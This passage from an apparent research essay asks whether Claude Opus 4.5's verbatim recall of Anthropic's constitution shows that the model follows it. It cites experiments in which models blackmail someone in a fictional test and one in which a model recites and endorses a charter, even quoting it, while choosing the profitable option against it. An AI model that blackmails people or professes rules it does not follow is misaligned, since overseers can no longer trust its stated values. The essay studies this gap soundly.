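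The looser measure suits a study of whether a model leaks data that a competitor could use. It would be too loose for the soul document, where changing "always" to "often" alters the advice but barely affects the overall meaning score. The study's other finding is more relevant to Claude: the model was more likely to memorize an example if similar ones had appeared earlier in training. Anthropic uses the constitution at several stages of training, and if it did the same with the earlier document, the repetition would have strengthened the memory.

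Barbero and colleagues' results for RL are more surprising. Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B learned from math questions through RL, which rewarded correct answers and not repetition of the questions, yet it reproduced some of the questions word for word. RL made the model more likely to generate many of the questions. For some, the probability rose a millionfold, from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵, though even then a question would appear only about once in 100,000 samples. They don't know what causes the increase.

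RL can therefore leave traces of text as well as behavior. RL alone is very unlikely to have taught Opus 4.5 a 14,000-token document, since these questions were short and most remained improbable. But if the document was in the model's prompt during some of the RL, it may have reinforced wording the model had already learned.

### Reciting, understanding and acting

Weiss's extraction is evidence only that the model can recite the document, meaning reproduce its wording. It isn't evidence that the model understands the document, in the limited sense of being able to answer questions about the contents and apply them to new cases, or that the model's choices follow the guidance even when nobody mentions it.

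Kutasov and colleagues recognized that a model might learn to recite the constitution perfectly without following it. They trained experimental models on different mixtures of synthetic documents, followed by a small amount of ordinary chat data. They tested the models on factual recall of the constitution, open-ended questions about values, and behavior in a fictional scenario where the model could blackmail someone. Models that recalled more facts also tended to do better on the other two tests, which the researchers took as a sign that the models were "somewhat internalizing" the content.

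That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because the models had trained on different amounts of text, and more training could improve recall and behavior separately. The same post reports that RL improved factual recall without improving scores on the open-ended questions, a result the researchers can't fully explain.

Their better evidence comes from changing the training and measuring the model's behavior. Training on a large set of constitutional documents and stories about well-behaved AI reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, so the models had not just learned the right response to the test. But the stories depicted good conduct and the reasons for it, so the reduction isn't evidence that training on a statement of values alone is enough.

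The researchers also compared documents with chat data by rewriting each document as a question and answer containing the same information. Models learned the facts better from documents, but the difference was smaller on open-ended questions. The researchers suggest that a model is used to learning facts from documents, whereas chat data may teach it that the assistant makes things up when asked about itself. If so, a long self-description that the model recalls accurately is more likely to come from training on documents than from practice answering questions about itself.

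The researchers found that Opus 4.5 answered open-ended questions differently depending on whether they asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think. The model had apparently learned some of the material as facts about a character called Claude without fully applying them to itself, a gap that a perfect recitation would not reveal.

#### Behavior without the text

In another experiment, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. Claude drafted each response, then rewrote it using the relevant section of the constitution. The training data included only the finished conversations. Training on three million tokens of them cut the model's average rate of misconduct across three tests from 22% to about 1%. Without the final rewrite, the rate was 19%. The constitution had a large effect on the model's behavior by improving the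 examples, and the model did not need to learn the document's wording.

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) built a public version of this kind of training in *Open Character Training*. They wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements for each of 11 personas, and used these to train three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. A larger model read the constitution and answered prompts in character, while each smaller model answered the same prompts without it. The researchers then trained the smaller model to prefer the larger one's answers.

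In the next stage, the trained model wrote 10,000 reflections on its character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers trained it on those. In one reflection, a Llama model with a relaxed persona wrote a biography of itself that listed "eight guiding principles". The researchers describe such passages as restatements of the constitution in the model's own words. A model can apparently learn to describe its principles largely by learning to behave in line with them, but it will paraphrase them. Opus 4.5's word-for-word recall is hard to explain this way.

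Training on self-descriptions also seems to have made the personas more stable. The researchers started conversations with an answer from the original, untrained model, then asked the trained one to continue. A classifier tried to identify the intended persona from the continuation, with these F1 scores (1 is perfect):

| Model | Before training on its own writing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
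| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The later models had more training, so the gains may not be due to self-description itself. The personas also mostly change the style of an answer. A sarcastic refusal is easy to tell from a caring one, but both are refusals. Staying sarcastic is also much easier than following a long document about when to refuse.

#### Recitation without the behavior

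*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) most clearly separates reciting rules from following them. Midtraining is a stage between a model's initial training and its training as an assistant. The researchers invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about a charter that covers how to choose crews fairly but never mentions cost.

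They next trained the model on 8,192 example assignments in which following the charter was also the most profitable choice, so the examples fit either motive. When the researchers later made the two conflict, the model followed the charter 90% of the time, so the documents had clearly influenced how it interpreted the examples. When they repeated the experiment with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favor profit over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. It still recited and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before.

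Interviews alone would not have revealed the difference between the two models. RL produced a similar split in a smaller model. The charter documents made a 34% difference to its choices after supervised training on the ambiguous examples, but only 8% after RL without written reasoning. A version that did reason in writing sometimes quoted the charter verbatim and then chose the profitable crew anyway. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

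Knowing a rule also didn't ensure that a model would apply it without practice. The researchers left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the example assignments, although the earlier documents covered them. Training on the documents raised compliance with those two clauses from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, but only from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B. The benefit shrank when the documents described the clauses instead of demonstrating them.

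Kutasov and colleagues are more optimistic. In their experiments, the benefits of constitutional documents persisted through RL. This is compatible with the results of Baines and colleagues, because Anthropic's later training aimed at harmlessness, which the documents also encouraged, while Baines and colleagues deliberately used ambiguous or conflicting examples. Baines and colleagues also ran most of their conditions only once, and they expect that leading companies have better methods. The other research they cite is mixed. Midtraining shaped what models learned from later examples in work on model specifications, which are documents that set out how a model should behave, but in OpenAI research its effects tended to disappear when the models learned to reason.

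Opus 4.5's recall of the document is, by itself, weak evidence of how the model behaves. It is a good reason to think the document was prominent in training, and a document that prominent probably affected behavior. Measuring the effect would require testing the model's behavior, especially where the document's guidance conflicts with its other training.

### Whether RL altered the memory

The critic who disputed the erotic example has a theory of how the model could have come to misremember the document. It runs as follows:

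1. The model stores the document in its weights during earlier training.
2. During RL, it draws on this memory to decide how to answer.
3. A judge scores the answer, and training adjusts every weight that contributed to it, including those that store the document.
4. If a slightly wrong version of the document leads to higher scores, training strengthens the wrong version.
5. When someone later asks for the document, the model recites the altered version.

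The critic suggested that a rule allowing operators to enable erotic content might have survived because it fit with the other powers the document gives them. Anthropic had presumably never trained the model on a case where following such a rule would lower its score.

Another user objected that learning edits human memories too. The critic replied that training a neural network adjusts everything upstream of an error at once, while a brain makes more local changes and so leaves distant patterns alone. The other user responded that this seems to imply that language models learn from fewer examples than people do, when the opposite appears to be true. The critic answered that people have other ways to learn efficiently, such as holding an experience in attention. This exchange doesn't settle much about the soul document, since a model's memory could change during RL whether or not human memories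 are more stable.

Another objection is that a false self-image can become accurate, because a model that keeps consulting a mistaken account of itself and acting on it will eventually behave as the account describes. The critic accepted that this could happen sometimes, but not always. It would fit the critic's report that Opus 4.5's behavior matched its recollection on a point where both departed from Anthropic's usage policy. But the behavior could also have shaped the recollection. The Llama model's biography suggests that a model can derive an account of its principles from its learned behavior, and Opus 4.5 might have filled a gap in its memory that way.

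The theory is possible, but several of its steps lack evidence. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Opus 4.5 relied on its memory of the document during RL, and it would not have needed to if the text was in its prompt. Research supports the general idea that RL can change what a model recalls. In Anthropic's experiments factual recall improved, though a test of general recall could miss one altered example.

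The charter experiment is a more serious problem for the theory. A small amount of further training reversed the model's choices but left its account of the charter largely intact, so the weights that govern behavior can evidently change without altering the model's memory of the text. That training was supervised and brief, and RL at Anthropic's scale might damage that memory more. Anthropic could test this by prompting versions of the model saved before and after RL for the same passage. The critic is probably right if the erotic example appears only in the later version, but if it appears in both, RL didn't create it.

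### Why later models are harder to test

Anthropic had not published the document when Weiss extracted it, so the model could not plausibly have learned it from a web page. Web pages became a possible source once his reconstruction was online, and a more likely one in January 2026, when Anthropic released the constitution for anyone to copy. A newer Claude model that recites the constitution may have learned it from Anthropic's deliberate training, from web pages that quote it, or from both.

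*Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* (2026) argues that the constitution and discussion of it will spread throughout future training data, with no clean way to filter them out silently. Other companies' models will learn about it too. Comparing models will therefore reveal less than it did in 2025, when Opus 4's reported failure to reproduce the text was at least slightly informative.

Opus 4.5 itself remains a good subject, as long as it can't use web search. Its weights predate both releases, so nothing published since can have affected what it recalls. Kutasov and colleagues took a similar precaution in their blackmail test, using models whose initial training ended before Anthropic published the scenario.

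Researchers can use an invented document to test whether newer models memorize training text. Baines and colleagues made up their charter, so a model that quoted it must have learned the wording from their training data. Anthropic could also test whether a new Claude model reproduces sentences that appear only in unpublished drafts of the constitution. Outsiders could collect the model's outputs, but only Anthropic could check them against the drafts.
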